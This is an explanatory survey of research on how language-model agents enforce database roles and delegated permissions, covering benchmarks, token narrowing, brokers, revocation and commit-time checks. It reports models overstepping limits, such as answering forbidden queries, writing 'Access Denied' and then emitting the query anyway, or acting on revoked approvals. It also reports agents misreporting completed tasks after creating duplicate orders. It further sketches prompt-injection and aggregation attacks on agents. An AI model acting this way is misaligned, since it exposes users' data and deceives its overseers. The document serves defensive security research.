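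Two benchmarks measure how well language models enforce database roles. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026; first version October 2025) compares three ways of getting a model to refuse. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) tests 13 models. Both add roles to existing collections of questions paired with correct SQL queries. They share two collections, Spider and BIRD, and BIRD's databases are larger and messier.

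### Which questions are allowed

Fei and colleagues treat a permission as a combination of a table, a column and an operation, such as reading the salary column of the staff table. A question is allowed if and only if:

permissions the reference query needs ⊆ permissions of the role

Suppose Lea plans the shop's shifts. Her role lets her read four columns of the staff table (name, department, hours and hourly wage) but not the fifth, salary.

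| Lea's question | Columns the reference query reads | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours did each department work? | department, hours | Answer |
| What is the average salary in each department? | department, salary | Refuse |
| Who has the highest salary? | name, salary | Refuse |

The last question is forbidden because the query has to sort the staff by salary, even though the answer is only a name. The model's own query must also stay within the role. If Lea asks an allowed question about hours and the model adds the average salary to the result, the model's query violates the role.

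A single reference query can be too strict a test. Lea could estimate salaries by multiplying hourly wages by hours, both of which she may read. Fei and colleagues would count this calculation as a violation, because their rule still requires a refusal. Klisura and colleagues define an allowed question more generously, as one that some permitted query can answer, although they seem to label each question by checking the query that came with it. Which definition is better depends on why the shop hides the column. The calculation defeats the purpose of hiding it if salaries are secret, but is a helpful workaround if Lea just doesn't need the column for her job.

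### One prompt, two prompts or training

Klisura and colleagues gave each database four roles. One could read everything, one only some tables, one only some columns of each table, and one very little. This produced about 19,600 test cases on 153 Spider databases and 35,800 on 80 BIRD databases. They compared three designs:

- **One prompt.** The model gets the question, the user's identity, the access policy and the schema, which lists the tables and columns. It writes either a query or a fixed refusal.
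- **Two prompts.** One model writes the query without seeing the policy. A second, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests, then compares the query with the policy and approves or rejects it.
- **Training.** The researchers fine-tuned two small models on Spider questions with roles attached.

The table shows results on Spider, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model and design | Forbidden questions refused | Refusals that were justified | Queries with correct results |
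|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 70.8% | 91.2% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two prompts | 86.2% | 89.3% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version), one prompt | 91.9% | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version), two prompts | 86.8% | 89.8% | 66.5% |
| Mistral 7B, one prompt | 56.1% | 64.2% | 8.9% |
| Mistral 7B, two prompts | 84.2% | 90.9% | 23.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 92.9% | 93.6% | 75.6% |

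The second prompt made most models stricter, but DeepSeek-R1 let more forbidden questions through with it than with the first. Even the trained Mistral, the best of these, failed to refuse 7% of forbidden questions. On BIRD, which it had not seen in training, it failed to refuse 19%, and 44% of its refusals were unnecessary.

The choice of checker also affects the results. When Llama 3.1 checked GPT-4o-mini's queries in place of GPT-4o-mini itself, the system refused 93.7% of forbidden questions, but only 52.7% of its refusals were justified.

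Long policies caused a similar problem. With two prompts on BIRD, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 86% for short policies to 53% for long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters. The system still refused 97% of forbidden questions under the long policies. The paper also reports that it wrongly allowed 33% of them, but the two figures cannot both be right under the paper's definitions.

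Small models such as Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway. A program that only extracts SQL from the output would run that query.

### Thirteen models on 53 databases

Fei and colleagues wanted roles that resembled real jobs, so they had a language model infer what each database was for and propose roles with permissions for particular columns and operations. Four people with database expertise reviewed the roles, and at least three had to approve them. The roles for 28 of the 53 databases passed at the first attempt, 16 passed after the model revised them, and the reviewers edited the other nine themselves. A program also added "data operators", roles with access to a large, randomly chosen part of each database.

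The result was 21,502 combinations of a question and a role. Besides Spider and BIRD, they cover LiveSQLBench, a harder collection that includes commands to change data. All models got the same instructions, including the role's permissions, with no examples. Results for six of them were:

| Model | Correct answers to allowed questions, BIRD | Needless refusals, BIRD | Violations, Spider | Violations, BIRD | Violations, LiveSQLBench |
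|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.3% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 56.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.6% | 0.9% | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.6% | 5.1% | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 61.2% | 0.1% | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The rates for violations and needless refusals are percentages of all questions, including those where that error was impossible or unlikely. About 65% of the BIRD questions are forbidden, so GPT-5's 10.5% violation rate means it mishandled up to 16% of the forbidden questions (10.5 ÷ 0.65). It needlessly refused about 2% of the allowed ones.

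Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model specialised in SQL, answered allowed questions slightly better than GPT-5 but almost never refused a question. Its violation rate on BIRD matches the share of forbidden questions. Skill at writing queries therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will comply with a role's restrictions.

GPT-4o-mini is the only model in both studies. With one prompt on Spider, it failed to refuse 29% of forbidden questions in Klisura and colleagues' test and at most about 36% in Fei and colleagues' test. On BIRD, the figures are 24% and at most about 46%, so the error rate depends heavily on how the researchers design the roles. The random data operators cause part of the difficulty. Without them, GPT-4o-mini's violations on Spider fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Weaker models may do better when permissions follow from a recognisable job.

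Fei and colleagues also found larger drawbacks to training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on Spider cut its violations from 36.9% to 4.3%. But the model then needlessly refused 19.9% of all questions, more than a third of the allowed ones, and its correct answers fell from 68.7% to 49.5%. Adding worked examples to the prompt instead of fine-tuning helped some models and made others worse.

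All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But violations rose from Spider to LiveSQLBench, so a low violation rate on simple questions may not carry over to companies with complicated databases.

### Hiding the forbidden columns

A developer might try to avoid the problem by leaving forbidden columns out of the prompt. Fei and colleagues tested this on BIRD by giving models either the whole schema or only the part their role could use. The database itself stayed the same. The table gives results for two of the five models, with average counts out of 1,534 questions:

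| | GPT-5-mini, whole schema | GPT-5-mini, permitted part | DeepSeek V3.2 Coder, whole schema | DeepSeek V3.2 Coder, permitted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 12.7% | 26.8% | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| Violations with a correct result | 43 | 30 | 329 | 54 |
| Violations with a wrong result | 151 | 380 | 436 | 561 |

Hiding columns greatly reduced the number of forbidden questions that DeepSeek answered correctly. The gain was small for GPT-5-mini, and its violations more than doubled.

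If Lea asks for average salaries and the model has the whole schema, the prompt shows that a salary column exists and that her role excludes it, so the model has a clear reason to refuse. If the model has only the permitted part of the schema, it has no sign that the data exists elsewhere, so it may use the hourly wage instead and give Lea a plausible answer to a different question. GPT-5-mini wrote about 266 queries that used only permitted columns when it should have refused, up from 126 when it had the whole schema.

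The model can also guess the name of a hidden column. GPT-5-mini tried to use real but forbidden columns 144 times when shown only the permitted part of the schema, compared with 69 times when shown the whole schema. Names like "salary" are easy to guess, and BIRD's public databases may have been in the model's training data.

These counts also show that a violation is not necessarily a leak. Even with the whole schema, nearly two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations used only permitted columns. A database would have run those queries without exposing a forbidden column, and the main harm would have been a misleading answer.

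### Permission to see only an average

Both benchmarks treat a column as either readable or forbidden, but a shop might want to let Lea see average salaries and not individual ones. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) adds two intermediate settings. One allows a column only inside a count, sum or average, and the other allows it only in conditions that select or join rows.

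Models do not follow these rules reliably. With the rules in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 broke them on 20.4% of Spider questions and 17.8% of BIRD questions. Miyamoto and colleagues also ran the two-prompt design with three open models on Klisura and colleagues' Spider data, where it let through violations on 0.5% to 28.8% of all questions.

Their own method uses a program, rather than the model's judgement, to enforce the policy. Whenever the query needs a column name, the program removes the names that the policy forbids in that position from the model's list of possible next tokens. For Lea, it would remove "salary" after SELECT but leave it available inside AVG(). If no permitted column remains, the system refuses.

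This method produced no violations in the types of SQL it supports, which cover about 92% of the reference queries. But the share of allowed Spider questions that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered correctly fell from 58.8% to 47.2%. The method also requires the developer to control which tokens the model can choose, so Miyamoto and colleagues could not apply it to Claude.

The rule itself has a gap. Lea could ask for this:

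```
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE name = 'Ben';
```

The query uses salary only inside an average, as the policy requires, but the average of one salary is that salary. A database view that returns averages only for departments with several employees would block this query.

### Refusal by the model and refusal by the database

As long as the connection uses Lea's role, correct grants protect the salary column from every query, including those from a hijacked agent. The model's refusal is less reliable. At GPT-5's rate on Spider, 1,000 questions a day would produce about 26 violations.

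A database is less helpful to the user, though. Lea may get only a permission error, and an agent may waste time trying to repair a query that can never succeed. Klisura and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 requests and up to three retries. An agent that did not check permissions first made 5,168 model calls, of which 3,168 were for requests that the policy forbade. Checking first reduced the total to 2,734 calls, with 734 for forbidden requests, and cut the average wait from 4.4 seconds to 0.5.

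An incomplete answer can do more harm than an error. Suppose a row rule limits Lea to her own branch and she asks how many hours the company worked. PostgreSQL adds up only the rows she may see and returns the total with no sign that others were left out, so she may mistake her branch's hours for the whole company's. Fei and colleagues mention a similar problem with Snowflake, which can silently mask values. A model given the policy could explain that the total covers one branch, or offer hours by department when Lea asks for salaries.

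It makes sense to let the database decide what Lea can read and use the model to explain the result. The model's mistakes then cause errors, needless refusals and misleading answers, but do not give her access to the salary column. Fei and colleagues also want the database to keep enforcing permissions, and present their benchmark as a test of the system that writes the queries.

For customers like Ana, the limits apply more to rows than to columns. Fei and colleagues tested row limits in a small study of 298 cases. GPT-5 violated the limits in 2.2% of cases and needlessly refused 9.2%, while DeepSeek V3.2 Coder violated them in 50.3%.

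### Deliberate attacks and combined answers

Both benchmarks use ordinary questions. Nobody tries to persuade the model that Lea has been promoted, plants instructions in the data or rewords a refused question until it works. The error rates therefore apply to honest users, and an attacker who can choose the questions and keep trying would probably get past the model more often. Both benchmarks also give the model the correct role each time. In an attack like the one on ServiceNow, the model would receive the wrong person's role and could apply it correctly while still giving the attacker data they shouldn't see.

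Neither benchmark tests whether a user can work out forbidden data from several permitted answers. Suppose Lea may see department averages. Five people in a department earn 3,000 euros a month on average. Ben joins, nobody else's pay changes, and the average rises to 3,100. She can calculate his salary:

6 × 3,100 − 5 × 3,000 = 3,600 euros

Each query is permitted, so a check that looks at one query at a time will allow both. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) proposes training models to recognise such combinations, and argues that rule-based database controls also fail against sophisticated versions of this attack. To prevent Lea's calculation, the shop would have to consider the answers she has already received or stop publishing exact averages for small departments.

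## Agents that delegate to other agents: limits, revocation and a tested broker

Lea could work out Ben's salary because the system checked each query separately. Similar gaps appear when several agents share a task. Developers often have a main agent break a task into parts and pass them to sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools.

Suppose the shop's support agent passes the photo of Ana's parcel to a sub-agent that judges damage. The sub-agent also needs to look up the order, and the simplest solution is to give it a copy of the support agent's token. That token also covers refunds and all of Ana's other orders. Because the sub-agent processes pictures and captions from outside the shop, it is an easy target for injected instructions, and once hijacked it could do everything the support agent can. The order system would receive the same token from both agents, so no one could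 tell from its logs which agent had requested a refund.

### Narrowing a token with macaroons

Attenuation means narrowing a permission when passing it on, so that the receiver never gets more than the giver had. Token exchange can do this, but the agent has to ask the authorisation server for each narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that its holder can narrow without asking the server.

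A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (which they call caveats) and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Each signature serves as the key for the next one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

Only the order system knows the root key K. When Ana's conversation starts, it gives the support agent a macaroon with the identifier `ana-5501`, which stands for full access to customer 17's orders, and the signature s₀. Before the support agent delegates the damage check, it adds two restrictions:

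s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 1041")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions in plain text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When the sub-agent makes a request, the order system recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

A request to read order 1041 passes. A request to refund it has a valid signature but fails the second restriction. If the sub-agent deletes "operation = read" from the list, the order system computes s₁, which doesn't match s₂, and the sub-agent cannot compute s₁ from s₂. It can add "order = 1042", but then every request fails, because no request concerns both orders.

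A restriction can also require proof from another service. The shop could require a confirmation from its approval system, valid for a few seconds, before anyone uses the macaroon for a refund. If a supervisor withdraws the approval, the system stops issuing confirmations and the macaroon becomes useless.

Macaroons are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it within its restrictions. Only a service with the root key can verify a macaroon, but that key also lets its holder create macaroons with no restrictions, so the order system cannot safely share it with the courier. Nothing forces the support agent to add restrictions either, so a hijacked agent can hand over its own macaroon unchanged, though never one with broader permissions.

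AgentCap, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao define it, uses fixed rules to narrow the authority in signed tokens at each delegation. A child token must have the same action and resource as its parent, and it cannot have a larger call budget or a later expiry time. It must also allow strictly fewer further delegations, which limits the length of the chain. These rules compare each child only with its parent, so by themselves they would let a parent with a budget of one call give two children a budget of one call each.

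### Four threats and eight requirements

*Delegation Without Trust*, the August 2026 paper in which Dantuluri and Sundi set out the untrusted-model property, examines delegation in existing agent software. It considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token that an attacker replays elsewhere, an injected instruction that gets an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. From these the paper derives eight requirements. The last column shows how far the Model Context Protocol's access rules meet them:

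| Requirement | What it means | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Every permission traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| Bound credentials | A token works only for the program that received it | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire quickly | Yes |
| Rotation | Keys change automatically | Partly or no |
| Revocation | A withdrawal quickly reaches every enforcement point | Partly or no |
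| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each action to its chain of delegation | Partly or no |
| Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure decides, whatever the model outputs | Partly |

Three entries are ambiguous because the paper's tables contradict each other on rotation, revocation and audit in MCP. The "partly" for bound credentials is also generous, because it is based on the audience check, which Drift's stolen tokens would have passed.

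LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular libraries for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, and its out-of-scope tool calls went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit. Like him, they note that these libraries don't claim to be authorisation systems, so the finding is about what developers have to add.

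Live MCP servers often fail to meet even the MCP specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which covered 7,973 servers. Over 40% offered their tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw.

### A broker between the agents and the tools

No single standard in the paper's comparison covers all eight requirements, so Dantuluri and Sundi combine several in a broker, a program that issues the agents' tokens and passes on their tool calls:

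1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker with a workload identity, which belongs to a running program instead of a person.
2. The user's login gives the main agent a token for the task.
3. To delegate, the main agent asks the broker for a new token. The broker narrows it to the sub-task, gives it a short lifetime and binds it to the sub-agent's identity. Only the agent to which a token is bound can delegate it further.
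4. The broker checks the token and its restrictions on every tool call, without consulting a model, and logs the chain of delegation.
5. If someone revokes a token, all the tokens derived from it stop working too.

The workload identity follows SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying programs. SPIFFE infrastructure checks what a program is and where it runs, then gives it a signed identity document and replaces that document automatically, so nobody has to keep a long-lived key in a file. Binding the token to this identity has the same purpose as DPoP and mutual TLS.

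The main test simulated 2,000 random delegations to measure what a compromised sub-agent could reach. With an unrestricted bearer token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 combinations of tool and resource every time, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker, exactly those covered by the task it had received. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each new token about 5.4, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

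Both reach figures follow from how Dantuluri and Sundi built the simulation. They gave the bearer token access to everything and chose tasks of one or two actions, so a real company with wider tasks would see a smaller drop in reach. The more useful result is that reach under the broker depends on the task, not on the size of the company's systems.

The broker also blocked one scripted attack for each of the four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but random guesses at an HMAC signature would practically never succeed, so this test mainly shows that the code has no crude parsing error. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected.

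Employees of VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, wrote the paper and have not released the broker's code. The tests used no live language model, and nobody has yet built the broker into the libraries the paper criticises. The broker is also an attractive target, because anyone who obtains its signing secret can forge any token.

A sub-agent can still be misused within its delegated task. If the damage-checking sub-agent is allowed to read order 1041 and report on it, a caption in the photo can lead it to report that an intact parcel arrived broken. The support agent then pays a refund that is within the limits of every token.

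### Two buyers and one kettle

Several narrow tokens can together permit more than the user authorised. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Suppose Ana asks her assistant for one kettle, and it sends sub-agents to two shops. If both find a good offer and buy it, Ana ends up with two kettles even though each sub-agent kept to its limit.

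A shared count of purchases does not solve this by itself. If both sub-agents check the count before either has bought anything, both see zero and go ahead. The system has to check the limit and claim the item in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. In PostgreSQL, a single command could do this:

```
UPDATE tasks SET reserved = reserved + 1
WHERE id = 7 AND reserved + bought + 1 <= item_limit;
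```

PostgreSQL locks the row while it changes it. The sub-agent whose command comes second has to wait, and then its condition fails:

| Event | Reserved | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sets a limit of one | 0 | 0 |
| Agent A reserves | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B tries to reserve, and the system refuses | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms A's purchase | 0 | 1 |

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, state the rule behind the table as an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times:

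reserved + committed ≤ budget

If every purchase needs a reservation and nothing is counted twice, the total stays within the budget however many sub-agents take part. But the rule covers only one task, so someone who splits a goal into five tasks gets five budgets. Wei and Xiong therefore add a running budget for each person. The support shop could use one to stop an agent from repeatedly paying out 100 euros, which ScopeGate's separate checks allow. Purchases then depend on access to the record of reservations, because Wei and Xiong require the system to refuse a purchase if an enforcement point cannot reach it. They prove properties of a design but do not measure a running system.

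### When the shop does not answer

Suppose agent A orders the kettle and gets no reply. The shop may never have received the order, or it may have accepted the order and sent a confirmation that didn't reach A. If A orders again, Ana may get two kettles, and if it gives up, she may get none.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle this in LIMBO, a simulation of six services for tasks such as billing customers and sending email. The test covered nine models and 25,930 runs with various faults. When a service had carried out the request and only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models looked up what had happened, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. The weaker models repeated it in 18%.

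But looking up the result can mislead an agent when the original request is still on its way:

1. At 12:00:00, agent A sends the order and gets no answer.
2. At 12:00:30, it checks the shop's list of orders, finds nothing and orders again.
3. At 12:01:30, the delayed original arrives, and the shop sells a second kettle.

In such cases the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Li proves that better reasoning cannot eliminate duplicates when the service doesn't recognise repeated requests. An agent that always finishes the task must eventually resend a lost request. It can't tell a lost request from one that is still delayed, so it will also resend a request that is delayed long enough. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When Li's simulated delays ranged up to two hours, even an hour of waiting per run worked less well than idempotency keys.

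With an idempotency key, the shop recognises the repeat, whenever the original arrives, and sells one kettle. When Li made every write in the simulated services accept a key and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, so the program around the model should attach the key, as ScopeGate requires. The agents' own reports don't help to find duplicates, because in 90% of the runs with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

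Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent might not repeat the same request after a timeout. It may change the order or try another shop, which won't recognise the first shop's key. The reservation covers this case if the system keeps it while the outcome is unknown, because agent A then has no allowance left to spend elsewhere. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, takes the same approach to computing resources. It releases a reservation if an operation definitely never started, and otherwise charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. The drawback is that if the first order never went through, Ana may have to wait for her kettle until someone gets an answer from the shop.

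### What revocation can still stop

If Ana changes her mind, the effect depends on how far the purchase has got:

| State of the purchase | Effect of revoking permission |
|---|---|
| No reservation yet | The system refuses any new reservation |
| Reserved but not sent | The system can cancel the purchase |
| Sent, outcome unknown | The system blocks a retry, but only the shop can cancel the order |
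| Completed | None, so Ana has to return the kettle |

Wei and Xiong enforce the first row by giving each grant a version number. Revocation raises the number, and the system refuses reservations under the old one. Information is harder to deal with than purchases, since nobody can take back an address that a sub-agent has already sent to a stranger. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates the question of which agents may continue from the question of whether effects they have already started can still occur. A single "revoked" status would not distinguish the two.

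Deciding which agents may continue gets complicated when they share helpers. Suppose the shop's refund agent and its warranty agent both delegate to the damage checker, and the shop withdraws the refund agent's delegation. Cancelling everything downstream of the refund agent would also disable the damage checker for warranty claims. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose cancelling only the agents that have no other source of authority. If G is the network of delegations and *e* the one withdrawn:

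agents to cancel = agents reachable in G − agents reachable in G without *e*

An agent is "reachable" here if an unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from the original grantor. The shop must also calculate the combined effect of simultaneous withdrawals, because the damage checker stays authorised if either delegation is removed alone but not if both are removed.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. In 320 of them, cancelling the whole branch would have cut off a shared agent that still had valid authority, and their rule kept that agent. The runs repeated 25 combinations of workflow and input twenty times each, so they are much less varied than 500 distinct cases would be. Another common approach, cancelling only within one company's systems, cancels too little. It would miss a sub-agent at the courier whose only authority came through the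 shop. VERA determines which agents should lose access, but not how quickly the revocation reaches them.

Under the rule, any surviving delegation is enough, which suits a company's own tools. To serve customers, the shop would again need to give the agent a separate identity in each conversation, as with Ibrahim and Li's framework.

### A list of current permissions is not enough

VERA's calculation needs the whole network of delegations. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simpler system, storing only a list of who may do what, would lose information needed for revocation. In the paper's main example, a company authorises a manager's agent, which authorises a second agent to export data. In a second version, the company has also authorised the second agent directly. The agents have the same access today in both versions, but if the company revokes the manager's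 authority, the export must stop in the first version and may continue in the second.

The number of such hidden differences grows fast. For one permission and N agents, Choi and colleagues prove that a single pattern of current access can conceal at least this many situations with different futures:

2^(N(N−1)/2)

With ten agents, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible combinations of delegations. A database can record which one applies in 45 bits, less than six bytes, but a summary in an agent's prompt can easily omit the one delegation that matters.

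To test this, the researchers built pairs of cases with the same current permissions, the same revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model solved a pair only if it got both answers right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from a 256-token summary. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so the second result reflects missing information, not the model's reasoning.

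Two open models, Qwen and Gemma, also did poorly when they had to keep their own record of delegations. Using a short memory that they updated as events came in, they solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs respectively. They solved 94 and 88 when given an exact record that fitted the same size limit. The memory therefore had enough room for the information, but the models often failed to keep it correctly or to use it.

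In another test, Qwen attempted eight forbidden actions when the authorisation check was only advisory, and all eight took effect. When the check could refuse actions, Qwen again attempted eight, and none took effect. Qwen still failed every pair, as it had with the advisory check, because blocking a forbidden action does not inform the agent which actions are allowed. The cases are artificial and the samples small, but the requirement to keep the delegations is based on the proof, not on these tests.

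### Checking authority when the effect happens

Even a perfect record helps only if the system checks it at the right time. An agent typically reads an approval, prepares an action and carries it out later, and somebody may withdraw the approval in between. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about approvals: 13 for OpenClaw, two for Cursor and two for Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something had changed. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it.

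Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation. When a service is about to make a change permanent, it must find one complete and current justification for that exact change. The approval must still be live, and the facts it relied on must still be true. Any earlier steps must be finished, the request must match what the approval covers, and the branch of work it belongs to must not have been cancelled.

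A single justification must meet all of these conditions. Suppose Mira approves Ana's refund when version 7 of the order record describes the parcel as broken. The courier then corrects the record to "arrived intact", creating version 8. Ben approves the refund against version 8 but withdraws his approval a minute later. If the system checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current record, Mira's approval passes the first check and Ben's passes the second. The refund goes through, although neither approval is valid for it.

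Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, looks for one justification that passes every test. The order system then repeats the test in the same indivisible step as the refund, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the two. If a separate service holds the approvals, it issues a single-use permit for the exact refund. The permit expires after a set time and usually remains valid until then, even if the approval is revoked. A long lifetime therefore leaves more time for a refund to go through on a revoked approval, but a short one may run out before a slow agent has finished.

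In the main experiment, five models worked through tasks whose instructions permitted a change only while its approval and conditions held. Midway, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often a model completed the task without authority when no enforced check stopped it:

| Model | No signal | Model received a notice | Model could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
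| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's filters refused some of the tasks. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 regularly checked for changes unprompted. No model can react to a change that comes after its last turn before the action. In tests with LangChain's approval add-on, the change came while the agent was waiting for approval, and the action ran before the model had another turn. All 28 of these unauthorised writes took effect without CommitGate, and none did with it.

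A refusal doesn't have to end the task. GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet were also tested on fixing software bugs and publishing the results, in 12 runs where the owner had secretly revoked permission to publish to production. With CommitGate, nothing reached production. In 11 runs the agent published instead to a staging area, which it had separate permission and instructions to use.

As with ScopeGate, the protected systems' perfect scores were largely guaranteed by the test's design, because its scoring applied the same rules as the check. A shop would not get the same results if it forgot to list a relevant fact, such as the courier's report, or left open another route to the refund. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Contention between agents is a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 agents held approvals for the same version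 of one record, the first change made the other 15 approvals out of date, so only one agent succeeded.

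## Combining the layers and testing the result

None of the controls covered so far is enough alone. For example, a token for customer 17 does not contain the 100-euro limit, and a check inside the agent's program does not stop a thief who contacts the order system directly. The shop would therefore combine several controls and need to know which ones still work when another fails.

### Ana's refund from login to record

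Ana's request for 60 euros back on order 1041 could go through the shop's systems like this:

1. Ana logs in on the website with her password and a code from her phone. The shop's login service issues a token that names her as customer 17.
2. The program around the model exchanges this token for a narrower one that works only at the order system. The new token names Ana as the subject and the support agent as the actor, permits reading orders and creating refunds, and expires after 60 seconds. It works only with a private key that the program holds. The model receives neither the token nor the key.
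3. The program offers the model the tools in the agent's support role, which can look up orders, search tickets, issue refunds and write replies.
4. The model looks up the order, reads the tickets about it and proposes a refund of 60 euros. A gate like ScopeGate compares this call with a policy that the shop's software fixed when Ana logged in. Order 1041 is on her list and the amount is below 100 euros, so the program attaches an idempotency key and sends the call.
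5. The order system checks the token and the proof that the sender holds the key. It takes the number 17 from the token and sets it for one database transaction, under a role with few rights.
6. PostgreSQL applies the row rules. It accepts the new row in the refunds table because order 1041 belongs to customer 17 and the refund exceeds neither the price of the order nor 100 euros. A uniqueness rule on the order number prevents a second refund.
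7. In the same transaction, the order system records the customer, the agent, the idempotency key and the version of the policy. It then pays the money to the card that Ana used for the order.

The customer number goes from the login to the database without passing through the model. The model supplies only the order number and the amount, and both the gate and the database check them. The model can't choose where the money goes, so injected text can't redirect the payment.

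### Three failures

Suppose a stranger's ticket tells the agent to refund 100 euros on order 1042. If the model attempts this, the gate blocks the refund because 1042 is not on Ana's list. If the gate is misconfigured, the row rules block it because the order belongs to customer 18. But if the ticket requests 100 euros on order 987, which is Ana's, cost 120 euros and arrived intact, every layer allows the refund. A stranger gains nothing from this because the money goes to Ana's card, but a dishonest customer could write such a ticket to support her own false claim. A stranger's ticket could also get the agent to include Ana's address in a reply that the stranger can read.

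If a thief copies the token from a log file and sends requests straight to the order system, bypassing the gate, the requests still fail at step 5 because the thief does not have the private key. A thief with both the token and the key could see Ana's orders and request refunds for up to a minute, but the row rules would still limit each refund to 100 euros. Stealing the order system's own database login would be much worse, because that login can set any customer number.

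In the last case, an administrator gives the support role a tool that exports the shop's ledger and forgets to remove it. A ticket then leads the agent to call the tool. Ana has no right to export the ledger, so under the intersection rule her token doesn't permit the export, and the gate's policy doesn't list the tool. Both protections disappear if the shop's software builds the gate's policy from the role and the export tool logs in to the database under its own account.

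| Layer | A ticket contains instructions | A thief copies the token | The role includes the ledger export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Blocks order 1042 | Blocks a thief without the key | Blocks the export, unless the tool has its own login |
| Role and tool list | Blocks tools outside the role | No effect | This is the layer that failed |
| Gate | Blocks order 1042 and amounts above 100 euros | No effect, because the thief avoids it | Blocks the export, unless the shop copies its policy from the role |
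| Row rules | Block order 1042 and refunds above the price or 100 euros | Limit the thief to Ana's orders and to 100 euros per refund | Block other customers' rows, unless the tool has its own login |
| Refund record | Blocks a second refund on an order | Blocks a second refund on an order | No effect |
| **Still gets through** | An undeserved refund on order 987, or Ana's address in a reply | Up to a minute's access to Ana's orders, if the thief also has the key | The whole ledger, if the tool has its own login and the gate copies the role |

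### Layers that share a fault

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss an attack with this probability:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is one attack in 1,000. Now suppose that 2% of attacks exploit something all three layers depend on, such as a stolen credential. If each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, it misses about 8.2% of the remaining ones, and the combined figure becomes:

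0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

The three layers now miss about 21 attacks in 1,000. A fourth layer that depends on the same credential would only reduce that to 20. If every miss had the same cause, three layers would miss 100 in 1,000, as many as a single layer.

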